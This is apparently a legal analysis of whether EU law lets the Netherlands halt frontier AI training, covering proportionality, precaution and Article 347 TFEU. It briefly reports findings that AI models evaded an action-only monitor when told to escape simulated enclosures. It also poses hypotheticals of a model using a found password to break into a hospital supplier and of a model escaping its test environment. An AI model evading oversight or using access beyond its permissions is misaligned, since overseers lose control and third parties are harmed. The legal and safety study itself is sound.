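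Whichever danger the government invokes, it must connect that danger to training. A half-trained model on an isolated cluster harms nobody, so a developer would argue that the state should regulate the release of the finished model instead. The government could answer that harm can come before release, because outsiders may steal the weights, staff may use early versions internally and a model may escape during testing. This is probably the most important factual point in the government's case, and general warnings about powerful AI would not prove it.

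Three official findings from British agencies in late 2026 show what the government could file as evidence and how a developer would respond. A Dutch court could consider them, but none concerns a training run in the Netherlands.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. This is strong evidence that the ability exists. OpenAI would point out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

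The same institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports the argument about loss of control. It found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this second finding shows that they can evade such a monitor but not that they are inclined to.

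The third finding supports both sides. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which makes the threat present as well as genuine. But the agency added that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Attackers were also using cheap open models, which a halt on new training would not remove.

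A developer would also cite the Dutch intelligence services' reassuring analysis of December 2024 and the cabinet's later rejection of a ban on superintelligent AI. To counter this evidence, a government would need a new assessment, preferably one completed before it issued the order. If it relied on secret intelligence, it would still have to disclose the essence of its reasons, as the Court required in *ZZ* (C-300/11, 2013), a case about a man whom the United Kingdom had excluded on security grounds.

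### How far precaution lowers the burden

The precautionary principle, which did not save the Austrian and Italian bans on GM crops, applies mainly to health, safety and the environment. Bellenghi describes how it eased the proportionality test in the mad cow disease case, *United Kingdom v Commission* (C-180/96, 1998). The Commission had banned exports of British beef while scientists were unsure of the risk to people. The Court accepted that this uncertainty made the ban appropriate, and it did not require the Commission to adopt the milder measures the United Kingdom proposed.

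That ruling is less useful to a member state than it seems, because the Court reviews complex decisions by EU institutions only for manifest errors. *NORDIC INFO* is a better precedent because it concerned a national measure. The Court cited precaution in giving Belgium more freedom in how it carried out border checks when the government could not know in advance which travellers came from high-risk areas.

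In *Commission v Denmark* (C-192/01, 2003), the Court held that a state cannot restrict a product because of purely hypothetical dangers. The state must first assess the risk as fully as the available science allows. If the studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely should the risk materialise, the state may restrict the product. Denmark had refused to allow foods with added vitamins unless its population needed the vitamins. It lost because it had applied this general rule without assessing each case.

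A government relying on precaution can therefore act without scientific agreement, but it must first investigate the risk. If experts disagree about whether a planned model could give novices serious help with biological weapons, a government that has commissioned an independent assessment may be able to act without waiting for them to agree, but merely citing the disagreement is not enough.

It is less clear whether a state can use the precautionary principle when it relies on public security alone. The January 2026 judgment rejected a mere "likelihood", which suggests that the principle would be of little help. Bellenghi finds that the Court sometimes takes a precautionary approach outside health and the environment, but the main examples, on relocating asylum seekers and approving state aid, concern decisions by EU institutions. Hungary invoked precaution to defend its restrictions on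 content about homosexuality and gender reassignment, but an Advocate General considered the law arbitrary without scientific evidence. In April 2026 the Court found that the law breached EU law on several levels, according to EU4GlobalOrder's *Commission v Hungary (Valeur de l'Union)* (2026).

A Dutch government would therefore benefit from presenting biological misuse as a danger to public health as well as to public security. It could make the same argument about cyberattacks on hospitals, though less convincingly. It would then have to treat the halt as provisional, because a measure based on uncertainty needs review as the evidence improves.

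### If the training only moves next door

A developer's most obvious objection is that the halt is not suitable for achieving its aim. Suppose the government wants to protect people in the Netherlands from a model that could help attackers. The developer sends its checkpoint to Finland, finishes the model there and releases it. An attacker can then use it against a hospital in Utrecht just as if the developer had trained it in Amsterdam. The halt has imposed costs on a Dutch company without protecting anyone, and a measure that cannot contribute to its aim is not suitable, however serious the danger.

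The government could first reply that member states may choose different levels of protection. In *Läärä* (C-124/97, 1999), Finland had reserved the operation of slot machines for a single licensed public body. The Court held that the need for a national system does not depend on whether other states have chosen a different one. *Omega* and *Alpine Investments*, the case on Dutch cold calls, support the same conclusion. This answers the argument that training cannot be dangerous if Finland allows it, but not the argument that the danger comes back across the border. That problem did not arise in *Omega* because Germany wanted to prevent simulated killing in Bonn, and games in Britain did not affect what happened there.

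A better reply is that a measure may contribute to an aim without achieving it alone. In *Commission v France* (C-262/02, 2004), French rules kept alcohol advertising at some foreign sports events off French television. The rules did not apply to major international events such as the World Cup, so French viewers still saw a lot of alcohol advertising. The Court upheld them because they reduced how often viewers might be encouraged to drink. In *Stoß* (C-316/07, 2010), private bookmakers challenged German betting monopolies that foreign websites could easily evade. The Court held that difficulty enforcing a monopoly against operators abroad did not in itself make the monopoly unlawful.

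On this reasoning, a halt would not have to stop every run. If four out of five halted runs resumed abroad, the halt would still prevent the fifth and delay the others, possibly by months where computing capacity is scarce. But neither precedent fits exactly. Foreign bookmakers who took German bets were breaking German law, whereas the developer in Finland would be acting lawfully. One finished model can also spread to every country, so preventing a fifth of the runs might prevent much less than a fifth of the harm.

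A partial measure must also be consistent. In *Hartlauer* (C-169/07, 2009), Austria required new dental clinics to prove they were needed but exempted group practices that offered the same treatment. The Court found the rule unsuitable because it did not pursue its aim in a consistent and systematic manner. The Netherlands would be vulnerable to the same criticism if it halted commercial training but let a national supercomputer train equally capable models, or subsidised data centres abroad for training. It could more easily defend letting existing models run, because their risks are better known than those of models not yet trained.

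Consistency creates a dilemma for the halting state. A halt that ignores relocation looks ineffective, but one that also blocks data exports and forbids residents to train AI abroad may look excessive. The government could ease this problem by warning the host state, sharing its evidence and asking the Commission to act. These steps restrict no one, and they would show that the government was trying to reduce the danger, not just keep it out of the Netherlands.

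No judgment appears to decide what happens when a security risk moves to another member state and threatens the first one from there. The existing cases suggest that relocation would weaken the justification for a halt without automatically defeating it. Much would depend on the government's aim. If it promised to protect the population from frontier AI, it would have to explain how a halt in one country could do so. If it wanted only to investigate an incident, or to gain a few weeks to prepare hospitals and banks, the delay itself would be part of the aim.

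Even then, the court would weigh a small benefit against the full cost to the developer. The developer might also argue that relocation increases the risk, for example if the new host state's inspectors know less about the model or the new cluster is less secure. A government would need evidence on that point too.

### An indefinite ban on all large training

Suppose the Dutch parliament prohibits all training runs above 10^25 operations, with no end date and no exceptions. The law applies equally to Dutch and foreign companies, and developers can tell from the threshold exactly which runs it covers. It would therefore avoid the faults of the national laws at issue in *Albore* and *Église de Scientologie*.

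The ban's breadth makes it harder to defend at the next step. The government would have to show a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat from every training run above the threshold, including one for a model that only predicts the weather. The number of operations is a rough guide to a model's abilities and is little evidence of how good the developer's security is. The British findings concern particular models from one company, so they would support restrictions on models with similar abilities better than a ban on every run above the threshold.

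The government could cite *Commission v Italy* (C-110/05, 2009), in which the Court upheld a ban on motorcycles towing trailers. Italy could choose a general and simple rule that drivers could understand and the police could enforce, even though other measures might also have protected road users. It did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work. A compute threshold has the same practical advantages. However, the Italian ban affected a minor use of motorcycles, whereas a halt to AI training would end a whole line of business.

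*Commission v Austria* (C-320/03, 2005) is a closer guide to so drastic a measure. To reduce air pollution, the province of Tyrol had banned heavy lorries carrying certain goods from a stretch of the Inn valley motorway. The Court held that before adopting such a radical measure, the authorities had to examine carefully whether less restrictive ones would do, and could reject them only if they were clearly inadequate. Austria had not done so. The Dutch government would likewise have to explain why it could not:

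- require independent tests at set points during a run;
- impose strict rules on securing weights and isolating clusters;
- require permission only for models with specified dangerous abilities;
- allow training but control the release of the finished model.

Relocation also weakens this version of the halt the most. Developers would know the rule in advance and could plan every future run in another state, so the law would delay few runs after the first months. Because the ban has no end date or review, the government could hardly defend it as a precaution taken while scientists gather evidence.

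On current evidence, the ban would probably fail the proportionality test, most likely because milder measures were available. However, *NORDIC INFO* shows that the Court can accept a general prohibition when a danger is acute and officials cannot tell the risky cases from the harmless ones. If several large training runs had led to serious incidents and experts could not identify the cause, a Dutch government might use that reasoning to defend a ban that expired after some months unless parliament renewed it.

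### A 60-day suspension of one run

Suppose a developer in Amsterdam is testing an early version of a model while the main training run continues. The model finds a password in its test environment and uses it to enter the network of a company that supplies software to hospitals. The developer's logs record each step, and Dutch inspectors confirm the logs. The minister stops the run for 60 days under a law that lists such intrusions as grounds for suspension. The order gives reasons, requires a review after 30 days and allows the developer to go to court immediately.

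This order is based on an actual intrusion rather than a forecast. The intrusion threatened an essential service, and the government can name the model, the method and the victim. The government must still show that the threat continues. The developer might say that it removed the password the same afternoon. The inspectors could answer that they do not yet know why the model used the password, or whether further training would make the model better at finding other ways out.

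The suspension also treats the developer differently from its competitors, but the minister can cite the incident as the reason. The minister could not rely on that reason if a Dutch company had reported a similar intrusion a month earlier and had been allowed to continue.

The developer's best argument is that a milder order would have been enough. The minister could have required the developer to disconnect the cluster from the internet, stop the tests or let inspectors watch the run. The government would need a technical reason why these steps were inadequate, for instance that the developer's own monitoring had missed the intrusion for two weeks. Without one, it could lose even this case. A carefully written order might therefore allow training to resume early once the developer had isolated the cluster and an independent tester had confirmed it.

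The cost is considerable but limited. If the run uses 8,000 processors that rent for €2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 60 days costs about €23 million. The developer can recover part of this by using the processors to run finished models.

The order could achieve part of its purpose even if the developer resumed the run in Finland. The inspectors would have the logs, a copy of the model and time to examine them, and they could warn the Finnish authorities before training resumed. The government should state in the order that its aim is to find the cause and prevent a repetition, because a court will judge the order's suitability against that aim.

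The time limit would lose much of its value if the minister kept extending it. Hungary introduced its fee on building materials in July 2021 for the duration of the COVID-19 pandemic, then extended it several times because of the war in Ukraine. The fee was still in force when the Commission went to court in February 2024. To justify a second 60 days, the government would need fresh evidence about the model. If it could offer only the original incident, it would be defending something close to an indefinite ban on one company.

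With a clear law and a documented reason for rejecting milder measures, the first 60 days of the halt would have a good chance of passing the proportionality test. The minister would have to prove much less than under a general ban, and the developer would know from the start what it had to do to resume training.

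## Article 347 TFEU: internal disturbances, war and threats of war

A halt that fails the proportionality test, or that the AI Act pre-empts, might still be lawful under Article 347 TFEU. This article covers measures a member state takes in war and a few comparable crises, and it goes much further than the ordinary public security exceptions. Koutrakos (2010) explains in *The Notion of Necessity in the Law of the European Union* that a state that can rely on it may depart from the whole of EU law, and that the Treaty does not limit the type of measure. The Netherlands could then set aside the AI Act, the ban on data localisation and the free movement rules.

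Moberg writes in *Internal Market Emergency* that the EU treaties contain no general state of emergency clause like those in many national constitutions. Article 347 comes closest, but it covers only the situations it lists.

### What the article requires

*Article 347* is one long sentence. It obliges member states to consult each other so that together they can prevent certain national measures from affecting the internal market. These are measures that a state "may be called upon to take" in four situations:

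- serious internal disturbances that affect the maintenance of law and order;
- war;
- serious international tension that constitutes a threat of war;
- the need to carry out obligations the state has accepted in order to maintain peace and international security.

The sentence expressly imposes only a duty to consult. It sets no deadline and does not specify what happens if the other governments object. Stefanou and Xanthaki (1995), in *Article 224 of the Treaty of Rome*, conclude that the state can act without their consent. Article 348 lets any member state challenge the measure in court, and that right would make little sense if the same governments had already had to approve it. One author they cite, Kuyper, thought that the article allowed only coordinated action, but most of the others disagree. One commentary accepts consultation after the measure has taken effect, as soon as the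 state's security interests permit. A Dutch minister who feared that a developer would send its checkpoint abroad overnight could therefore probably issue the order first and consult the other governments the next morning.

The source of the power to act is less clear. Article 347 does not expressly permit a state to depart from EU law, and mentions national measures only as a subject for consultation. Koutrakos finds the drafting strikingly poor, and reads the words "called upon" as suggesting that the article acknowledges a duty states already have as sovereigns rather than granting them a right. In *Kadi* (C-402/05 P, 2008), on the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets, the Court of Justice remarked in passing that the article "implicitly permits" obstacles to the common market when a state carries out its peace and security obligations. It added that the article does not authorise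 departures from fundamental rights.

If the article grants the power, a halt has a basis only if it fits one of the four situations. A government could argue instead that the article presupposes the power, so that its right to protect its population exists independently of the article and the list only describes typical cases. Koutrakos does not draw that conclusion. He treats the four situations as binding conditions, along with the duty to consult and the general duty of sincere cooperation between member states and the Union.

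### Supervision under Article 348

Article 348 provides two checks. The first applies if a measure distorts competition in the internal market, in which case the Commission must examine with the state concerned how to adjust the measure to the Treaty rules. A Dutch halt would probably distort competition, since French and Finnish developers could continue training while their Dutch rivals could not. The Commission might suggest an end date or an exemption for smaller training runs.

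Under Article 348, the Commission or any member state can also go directly to the Court if it believes that a state is making improper use of Article 346 or 347. In an ordinary infringement case, the Commission must first send the government a formal letter and a reasoned opinion, which can take months. Article 348 skips both steps, and the Court rules in private (in camera). According to *The Enforcement of European Union Law*, a 1996 article in the *Houston Journal of International Law*, this privacy allows the accused state to use top secret information in its defence, which would help a government with intelligence about a dangerous model. But Stefanou and Xanthaki point out that the state loses the chance to negotiate with the Commission before the case reaches the Court, though they see the consultation under Article 347 as a partial substitute.

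### How governments have used it

Article 347 was Article 224 of the Treaty of Rome until 1999, and then Article 297 of the EC Treaty until 2009. Stefanou and Xanthaki counted eight cases before the Court that mentioned it:

| Case | Measure in dispute | What became of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| *Commission v Italy* (7/61, 1961) | Italian suspension of pork imports | the Court ignored it |
| *Salgoil* (13/68, 1968) | Italian import restrictions | the Court warned against wide interpretation of such clauses |
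| *Ugliola* (15/69, 1969) | German rules on crediting military service to workers | the Court found the article irrelevant |
| *Campus Oil* (72/83, 1984) | Irish duty to buy from the state refinery | Ireland did not rely on the article |
| *Johnston* (222/84, 1986) | exclusion of women from armed police work | the Court did not need to decide |
| *Commission v Greece* (305/87, 1989) | Greek limits on property purchases by foreigners | Greece raised it too late |
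| *Richardt* (C-367/89, 1991) | Luxembourg's transit licence for strategic goods | the Court relied on other law |
| *Commission v Greece* (C-120/94) | Greek embargo on a neighbouring country | the Commission withdrew the case |

Some governments gave the clause little thought. Italy, for example, tried to rely on it in 1961 by referring to "specific events of an extremely serious nature", but did not develop the argument, and neither the Court nor its Advocate General answered it.

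In *Campus Oil*, the Commission considered whether Ireland could have invoked the article, although it had not done so, and found it hard to see how restricting oil imports would remove a threat to oil supplies. On this view, the measure must help to end or prevent the crisis that the state invokes. A developer could use the same reasoning against a government that stopped AI training in response to a crisis that training had not caused.

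Governments have had more success with the clause in foreign policy. In *Public Security Exceptions and EU Free Movement Law*, Koutrakos notes that member states invoked it in the late 1960s and 1970s to impose economic sanctions. When the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands conflict in 1982, the Council discussed them under the same clause, according to Stefanou and Xanthaki, and nobody took the United Kingdom to court. These measures all targeted countries outside the Community, whereas a halt to AI training would mainly affect companies and customers within the single market, where no government has yet won a case by relying on the clause.

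### Northern Ireland and the *Johnston* case

The conflict in Northern Ireland was the most obvious candidate for a serious internal disturbance. In May 1972, before the United Kingdom joined the Community, an MP asked how far the clause would apply if the troubles continued. The minister declined to answer because the question was hypothetical (Hansard, 1972).

The question reached the Court fourteen years later. The Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary had decided that women officers should not carry firearms, and he refused to renew Marguerite Johnston's full-time contract because armed men were to do the work. She complained of sex discrimination. A minister then certified that the refusal served national security and public safety, and under the law of Northern Ireland the certificate was conclusive proof that it did.

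The United Kingdom argued that the article gave states substantial power to choose their measures in such a crisis. Johnston replied that the government had not consulted the other member states and that dismissing her did nothing to resolve the conflict. The Commission accepted that the situation in Northern Ireland could count as a serious internal disturbance but thought the Court should decide the case under the Equal Treatment Directive.

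The Court agreed with the Commission on that last point. It held that the Treaty contains no general exception for public safety, and described the clause as concerning "a wholly exceptional situation". The Court did not have to decide whether the clause applied, because the directive allowed for some public safety considerations. It also held that a minister's certificate could not prevent a court from reviewing the decision. Advocate General Darmon had advised in the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1986) that public order may affect the scope of judicial review but cannot remove the right to go to court.

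A Dutch government could not end a lawsuit by certifying that an AI emergency existed. The judges would probably turn to Article 347 only after finding that no ordinary exception could justify the halt.

### The Greek embargo

On 16 February 1994, Greece closed the port of Thessaloniki to goods travelling to and from the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, now North Macedonia, except for humanitarian aid. A few days later it banned imports from the country and extended the blockade to all Greek customs posts. The blockade stopped about 80% of the country's trade and nearly all its fuel oil supplies. Vanhamme (1994), in *Order of the Court in Case C-120/94 R*, describes the embargo as a reaction to the country's refusal to give up the name "Macedonia" and remove the star of Vergina, an ancient Greek symbol, from its flag. Greece also objected to parts of the country's constitution. In *Commission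 of the European Communities v. Hellenic Republic* (1995), the *American Journal of International Law* reports that Greece saw these as a threat to its territorial integrity and national identity.

The Commission sued in April 1994, using the direct procedure for the first time. It argued that Greece faced none of the listed situations and was using sanctions to force concessions from a weak neighbour with a very small army. Greece replied that external security was not a matter for the Court, and cited a UN mediator's warning that peace in the region might be at risk. Other governments had little sympathy for Greece. Hansard (1994) records that a British minister called the embargo unjustified and supported the Commission's decision to sue.

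The Commission also asked for an immediate order suspending the embargo, which the Court refused on 29 June 1994. The Court could not establish whether Greece had broken the law without examining the case in detail, and it would have had to make political judgments about the harm and who had caused it. The Commission had not shown irreparable harm to traders in the Community. Harm to a country outside the Community did not count, because the Commission's task under this procedure was to protect Community interests.

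A court might reach a different conclusion on harm in a challenge to a Dutch halt, because a French hospital or a German-owned data centre in Amsterdam could suffer losses within the Union. The court would still have to decide whether money could later compensate for those losses.

### What Advocate General Jacobs proposed

Advocate General Francis Jacobs delivered his opinion on 6 April 1995. He found that the embargo broke the Community's common trade rules unless the exceptional clause covered it, then examined the two situations Greece had invoked.

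Jacobs rejected the claim of internal disturbance. He reasoned that because the clause allows a state to suspend all the rules of the common market, it must require much more than the unrest that can justify an ordinary public policy exception. He described the required level of disturbance as "a situation verging on a total collapse of internal security". Greece had pointed to public anger, demonstrations and the risk of disorder, but Jacobs found its evidence vague and unsubstantiated. According to press reports, a million people, about a tenth of the Greek population, attended one rally in Thessaloniki in March 1994, but the police do not appear to have lost control.

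He was far more generous to Greece on the threat of war. He wrote that judges have few legal standards for deciding whether international tension is serious enough to threaten war, so they must take the point of view of the state concerned. Each state has its own history and geography, he added, and "security is, moreover, a matter of perception rather than hard fact". Given the wars in the Balkans and the sincere fears of the Greek government and people, he could not call Greece wholly unreasonable, even if the threat of war was long-term and remote.

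Jacobs also considered whether Greece had misused its powers. He thought the clearest example of misuse would be an embargo that really served to protect domestic industry. The Commission suggested Greece could have limited the embargo to military goods and strategic supplies. Jacobs thought many informed commentators would consider the embargo an overreaction, but that this was a political assessment which the Court was poorly equipped to make. In testing proportionality, he looked mainly at the effect on the Community and found it slight. According to Greek figures, the Community's lost exports amounted to 0.067% of its total exports.

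This part of the opinion would help a state that halted AI training less than it first appears. A halt to frontier training could interrupt services across the Union and leave expensive data centres partly idle, so its effect on the internal market might be much greater than the embargo's.

### Consultation and the end of the case

Accounts differ on whether Greece consulted its partners. The Irish government told parliament that Greece had acted without consulting the Commission or the member states (Oireachtas, 1994). Stefanou and Xanthaki write that Greece announced its decision to the other states' ambassadors and through COREU, the governments' diplomatic message network, and consider that sufficient. But announcing a decision already taken gives the others little opportunity to agree on joint steps. Koutrakos criticises Jacobs for not discussing the point.

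Greece and its neighbour settled most of the dispute in September 1995. The neighbour agreed to change its flag and continue talks about its name, and Greece lifted the embargo in mid-October. The Commission withdrew the case at the end of that month, although Greece had wanted a judgment to vindicate it.

The Court has therefore never interpreted the clause on the merits. Bellenghi notes that only Advocates General have discussed its interpretation, and that nobody has used the special procedure since. Jacobs's opinion remains the most detailed judicial analysis, but it does not bind any court.

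### Sovereign reserve or reviewable exception

Lawyers disagree about how much of this power courts can review. Stefanou and Xanthaki emphasise national sovereignty. In their view, national security is a state's ultimate responsibility, and the state decides whether to act even if every other government objects. They criticised the Commission for going to court over the embargo so quickly. But they also report the view that judges may carry out a limited review, asking whether a reasonable state would have considered the situation serious and the measures necessary.

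Koutrakos puts more weight on EU law. He rejects the idea of a reserved domain and cites Koen Lenaerts, a judge of the Court, who wrote that member states have "no nucleus of sovereignty" that they can invoke against the Community. The Commission's role and the special court procedure show that even the most serious measures stay within the legal system. But he accepts that governments need wide discretion, and he calls Jacobs's approach nuanced and balanced.

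The Houston article raises a different objection. It argues that the subjective test is persuasive as law but has troubling results, because Greece was much stronger than its neighbour and should have been able to assess the danger more accurately.

The treaty text supports Koutrakos's view that courts have a role, since Article 348 would have no purpose if they had none. In November 1994 the British government also accepted that the Court had jurisdiction to interpret these articles (Hansard, 1994). It is harder to say how closely judges would examine a government's fears. Jacobs left that assessment to the state in matters of war but demanded solid evidence of internal disorder. A government planning to halt AI training would need to know which standard applied to it.

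### Unrest over AI

Suppose companies replace large numbers of Dutch workers with AI, riots break out in several cities and a crowd sets fire to a data centre. The government halts AI training to calm the public. If the police can restore order, even with difficulty, the disturbance falls well short of what Jacobs required. The commentators whom Stefanou and Xanthaki cite would accept local disturbances only if they needed large-scale intervention by the security forces.

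The developer could also argue that the state should protect the data centre instead of closing it. In *Commission v France* (C-265/95, 1997), French farmers attacked lorries carrying fruit and vegetables from other member states, and the authorities did too little to stop them. The Court held that fear of unrest did not excuse France unless it could show that it lacked the means to deal with the consequences of acting. A Dutch government might meet that condition if rioters controlled parts of several cities and soldiers could not protect both hospitals and data centres. It would also need some evidence that stopping training would get the rioters off the streets.

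### An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure

If an attack using AI shut down the electricity grid for a week, leading to looting and leaving the emergency services unable to respond, the government could credibly invoke a serious internal disturbance. A shorter attack that cost companies billions of euros but caused no public disorder would probably not qualify, because the article refers to law and order, not economic damage.

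As with an ordinary public security defence, the government would have to connect the attack to training. If criminals had used a model that was already available, the government would face the objection that the Commission raised in *Campus Oil*, because stopping the next training run would not restore the power. The government's case would be much stronger if the attack came from a model still in training, such as one that had escaped from its test environment and was using the developer's computers to continue the attack. Shutting down the run would then help to end the disturbance.

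If a foreign government was behind the attack, the Netherlands could also rely on war or a threat of war. It would have to explain why it blamed that government, but investigators often need weeks or months to trace a cyberattack. An attack by criminals acting for money would not fall within either category.

### Tension between powers over a training project

Jacobs's reasoning would help most if a foreign power saw a training run as a military threat. For example, a nuclear-armed state might warn that it will attack a data centre near Amsterdam unless the developer stops training a model that could disable that state's defences. The Dutch government might then halt the run while diplomats negotiate.

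This would be serious international tension in the ordinary sense, and the halt would respond directly to its cause. Judges would be reluctant to question the government's fear of attack. A developer might argue that giving in would encourage further threats, but Jacobs considered that courts have no legal means of deciding whether a measure will calm a conflict or make it worse.

The objection that training could move elsewhere would also be weaker here than in most other cases. If the training run moved to Finland, the foreign power might threaten Finland instead, but the Netherlands would no longer be the target. The halt would achieve a national aim, though at another member state's expense, and Finland could reasonably expect the Netherlands to consult it first.

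General rivalry over AI would be harder to fit into Article 347. Two powers might compete for years to build the most capable model without coming close to war. The commentators accept that a war between two non-member states can qualify, but the Dutch government would still have to explain how the rivalry endangered the Netherlands and why stopping one training run there would reduce the danger.

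### A future international duty to halt

The fourth situation does not require a disturbance or threat on Dutch territory. If the UN Security Council ordered all states to stop training runs above a certain size, the Netherlands would have to comply because it accepted the Council's binding decisions when it joined the United Nations. It could then rely on Article 347 even if the AI Act would otherwise prevent a halt. The EU usually carries out the Council's sanctions through its own legislation. It might do the same here, and then no state would need to act alone.

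A new treaty could have the same effect if its purpose was to maintain peace and international security. An agreement aimed at protecting consumers or jobs would not qualify. The September statement on frontier AI by 21 countries and the Commission would not qualify either, because it is only a political declaration.

The Netherlands could not easily create such an obligation itself. If it signed a treaty with one friendly country and then cited that treaty as a reason to ignore EU law, the Commission could accuse it of improper use of Article 347. The EU also has exclusive power to conclude international agreements that may affect its common rules or alter their scope. The Netherlands therefore might not be allowed to sign a treaty on AI training, depending on whether the AI Act covers training, which is uncertain.

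### A catastrophe that has not happened yet

Many supporters of a halt would instead cite the fear that a future model could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people. The wording of Article 347 fits that fear badly. It refers to measures "in the event of" disturbances, war or tension, which suggests that the event must already have begun. The drafters mentioned a threat only in connection with war, and they included no category for accidents, epidemics or dangerous technologies. By comparison, Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers any "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The Court said in *Johnston* that such exceptions do not allow a wide interpretation, which makes it harder to add a similar category to Article 347 by analogy.

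A government could answer that this reading defeats the purpose of the article. If an uncontrolled AI system could destroy the state's ability to keep order, a power that became available only after the collapse would be useless. Greece's European affairs minister made a similar point in 1994, saying it was preferable to use the clause before people started burning lorries. Jacobs accepted that a threat could be long-term and remote, and he judged it by what the government and population sincerely believed. A Dutch government could ask for the same test if its belief that a catastrophe was approaching was documented and widely shared.

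This is a serious argument, but Jacobs's opinion only partly supports it. He applied the subjective test to a possible war with another country. When Greece relied on the risk of internal disorder, he asked for evidence and rejected the claim. An AI accident is more like internal disorder than war, unless the danger is that states will fight over the technology. Accepting the argument would also let each government suspend EU law whenever it sincerely feared a future disaster, whether from AI, a laboratory virus or a neighbour's nuclear power station.

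A court would therefore probably refuse to apply Article 347 to a halt based only on forecasts. It could decide differently if a series of incidents had already overwhelmed the authorities and experts expected worse within days. The article would then cover the existing disturbance, and the forecasts would help show why a halt was needed to end it.

### No power over the host state

Even if Article 347 applied, it would release only the halting state from its obligations. Besides stopping training on its territory, the Netherlands might then temporarily forbid the developer to send its checkpoint or processors to Finland, a ban that EU law would otherwise severely restrict. If the Netherlands acted before the developer had copied the checkpoint, the ban could help keep the training run from moving.

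Once the checkpoint had reached Finland, Article 347 would give the Netherlands no power to stop the training there, and Finland would not have to recognise the Dutch halt. The duty to consult does not change this, because it is meant to protect the internal market from the effects of the Dutch measures. Finnish ministers could come to the meeting to ask for a shorter halt and fewer export restrictions. They could also find the Dutch evidence persuasive and order their own halt, but they would need a legal basis, and a crisis confined to the Netherlands might not provide one.

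### Article 346 and the 1958 arms list

Article 346 is the other provision that Koutrakos classes as wholly exceptional. It allows a state to take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests if they concern the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. The products covered are on a list that the Council drew up on 15 April 1958 and can change only unanimously, on a proposal from the Commission. The list includes military electronic equipment, so a state might use the article to stop the training of a model built solely to guide missiles. The article would not cover a general-purpose model merely because an army could also use it, and measures under it must not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. Article 346 also lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.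 This would be more useful to a state that halts training, because it could protect the intelligence behind the halt, but it would not provide a legal basis for the halt itself.

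## Emergency arguments outside Article 347

If a court refuses to apply Article 347, a Dutch government could still argue that the emergency itself justified the halt. The Court of Justice accepts such arguments when the Treaty or an EU law grants emergency powers. Without such a grant, the government would have to persuade the judges that a grave enough crisis suspends the ordinary rules, an argument with little support in the case law.

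### Why a crisis does not create its own exception

Bellenghi finds that the Court reaches much the same result whether or not a law has an emergency clause. If the law has one, the Court does not add a wider exception for worse emergencies. In *McDonagh* (C-12/11, 2013), Ryanair argued that it did not have to look after passengers stranded by the eruption of an Icelandic volcano, because the eruption was "super extraordinary" and so went beyond the "extraordinary circumstances" in the EU regulation on cancelled flights. The Court held that the regulation covered all circumstances beyond an airline's control, however serious.

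The Court does not read an exception into legislation that does not provide one. In *AGET Iraklis*, the Greek redundancy case, it held that an acute economic crisis did not allow Greece to depart from a directive that had no safeguard clause. Article 114 TFEU requires the legislature to include such clauses where appropriate, so the Court in effect presumes that an omission was deliberate. The Netherlands could argue that leaving general-purpose models out of the AI Act's safeguard procedure was a mistake serious enough to make the Act invalid, but Bellenghi considers the choice of whether to include a safeguard largely a political one for the legislature.

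The government would also find it hard to rely on an emergency clause written for another purpose. *PAN Europe* (C-162/21, 2023) concerned an emergency procedure that lets states authorise pesticides outside the ordinary approval system. The Court held that states could not use it for seed treatments that the Commission had specifically banned. A Dutch authority would face a similar objection if it tried to stop a model's training with the AI Act's provisional measures, which are meant for risky AI systems.

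### French holiday refunds during the pandemic

The most detailed ruling on the subject is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *UFC* (2023). A 2015 directive requires tour operators to refund customers in full within 14 days if unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances prevent a package holiday. In March 2020 the French government suspended this duty for contracts cancelled between 1 March and 15 September. Operators had three months to offer a credit note valid for 18 months. They had to refund the customer only if the note was still unused when it expired, so a customer could wait 21 months for the money.

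France had more than 7,000 registered travel and holiday operators, which faced mass cancellations and almost no new bookings. The government feared that immediate refunds would bankrupt many of them and leave their customers with nothing. The credit notes came to about €990 million, a tenth of the sector's turnover in a normal year. Two consumer associations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the order, and the court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

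The Court first held that a refund means money. Three other governments argued that a worldwide pandemic was too large to count as the kind of circumstance the directive covered. The Court replied that if a local outbreak of disease qualifies, a global one must too. France argued that the pandemic's scale also made it a case of *force majeure*, a legal excuse for failing to meet an obligation because of events outside one's control. The Court held that the directive's own clause already implemented that concept exhaustively. Since the directive fully harmonised the subject, France could not add an exception.

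Slovakia tried a different route. It argued that the pandemic had prevented states from carrying out their duty to apply the directive. The Court left open whether a state can use this defence before its own courts, because the French order would have failed anyway for three reasons:

- It released every operator from the duty, including those that could afford to pay.
- France could have helped operators in lawful ways, for example with state aid or by encouraging customers to accept vouchers voluntarily.
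- A delay of up to 21 months was not limited to the time needed to overcome the difficulties.

The Conseil d'État could not postpone the annulment to soften its effects either. The Court has let national courts keep an unlawful measure in force temporarily to protect the environment or avert a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply, but it did not accept travel companies' finances as a comparable reason. A Dutch government might have a better claim to keep an unlawful halt in force temporarily if the halt protected the power grid from an attack.

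A general halt to AI training would share the first fault of the French order, because it would also stop developers that had caused no danger. But *UFC* does not show that the AI Act rules out a halt, because the travel directive expressly forbids states from adopting different rules, and the AI Act has no such provision on training. The ruling would defeat an emergency argument only if a court first decided that the Act covers training.

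### The asylum cases

Article 72 TFEU protects member states' responsibilities for law and order and internal security from the Treaty's rules on borders, asylum and police cooperation. It does not cover AI training, but other EU laws contain similar wording, so the Court's interpretation of it matters.

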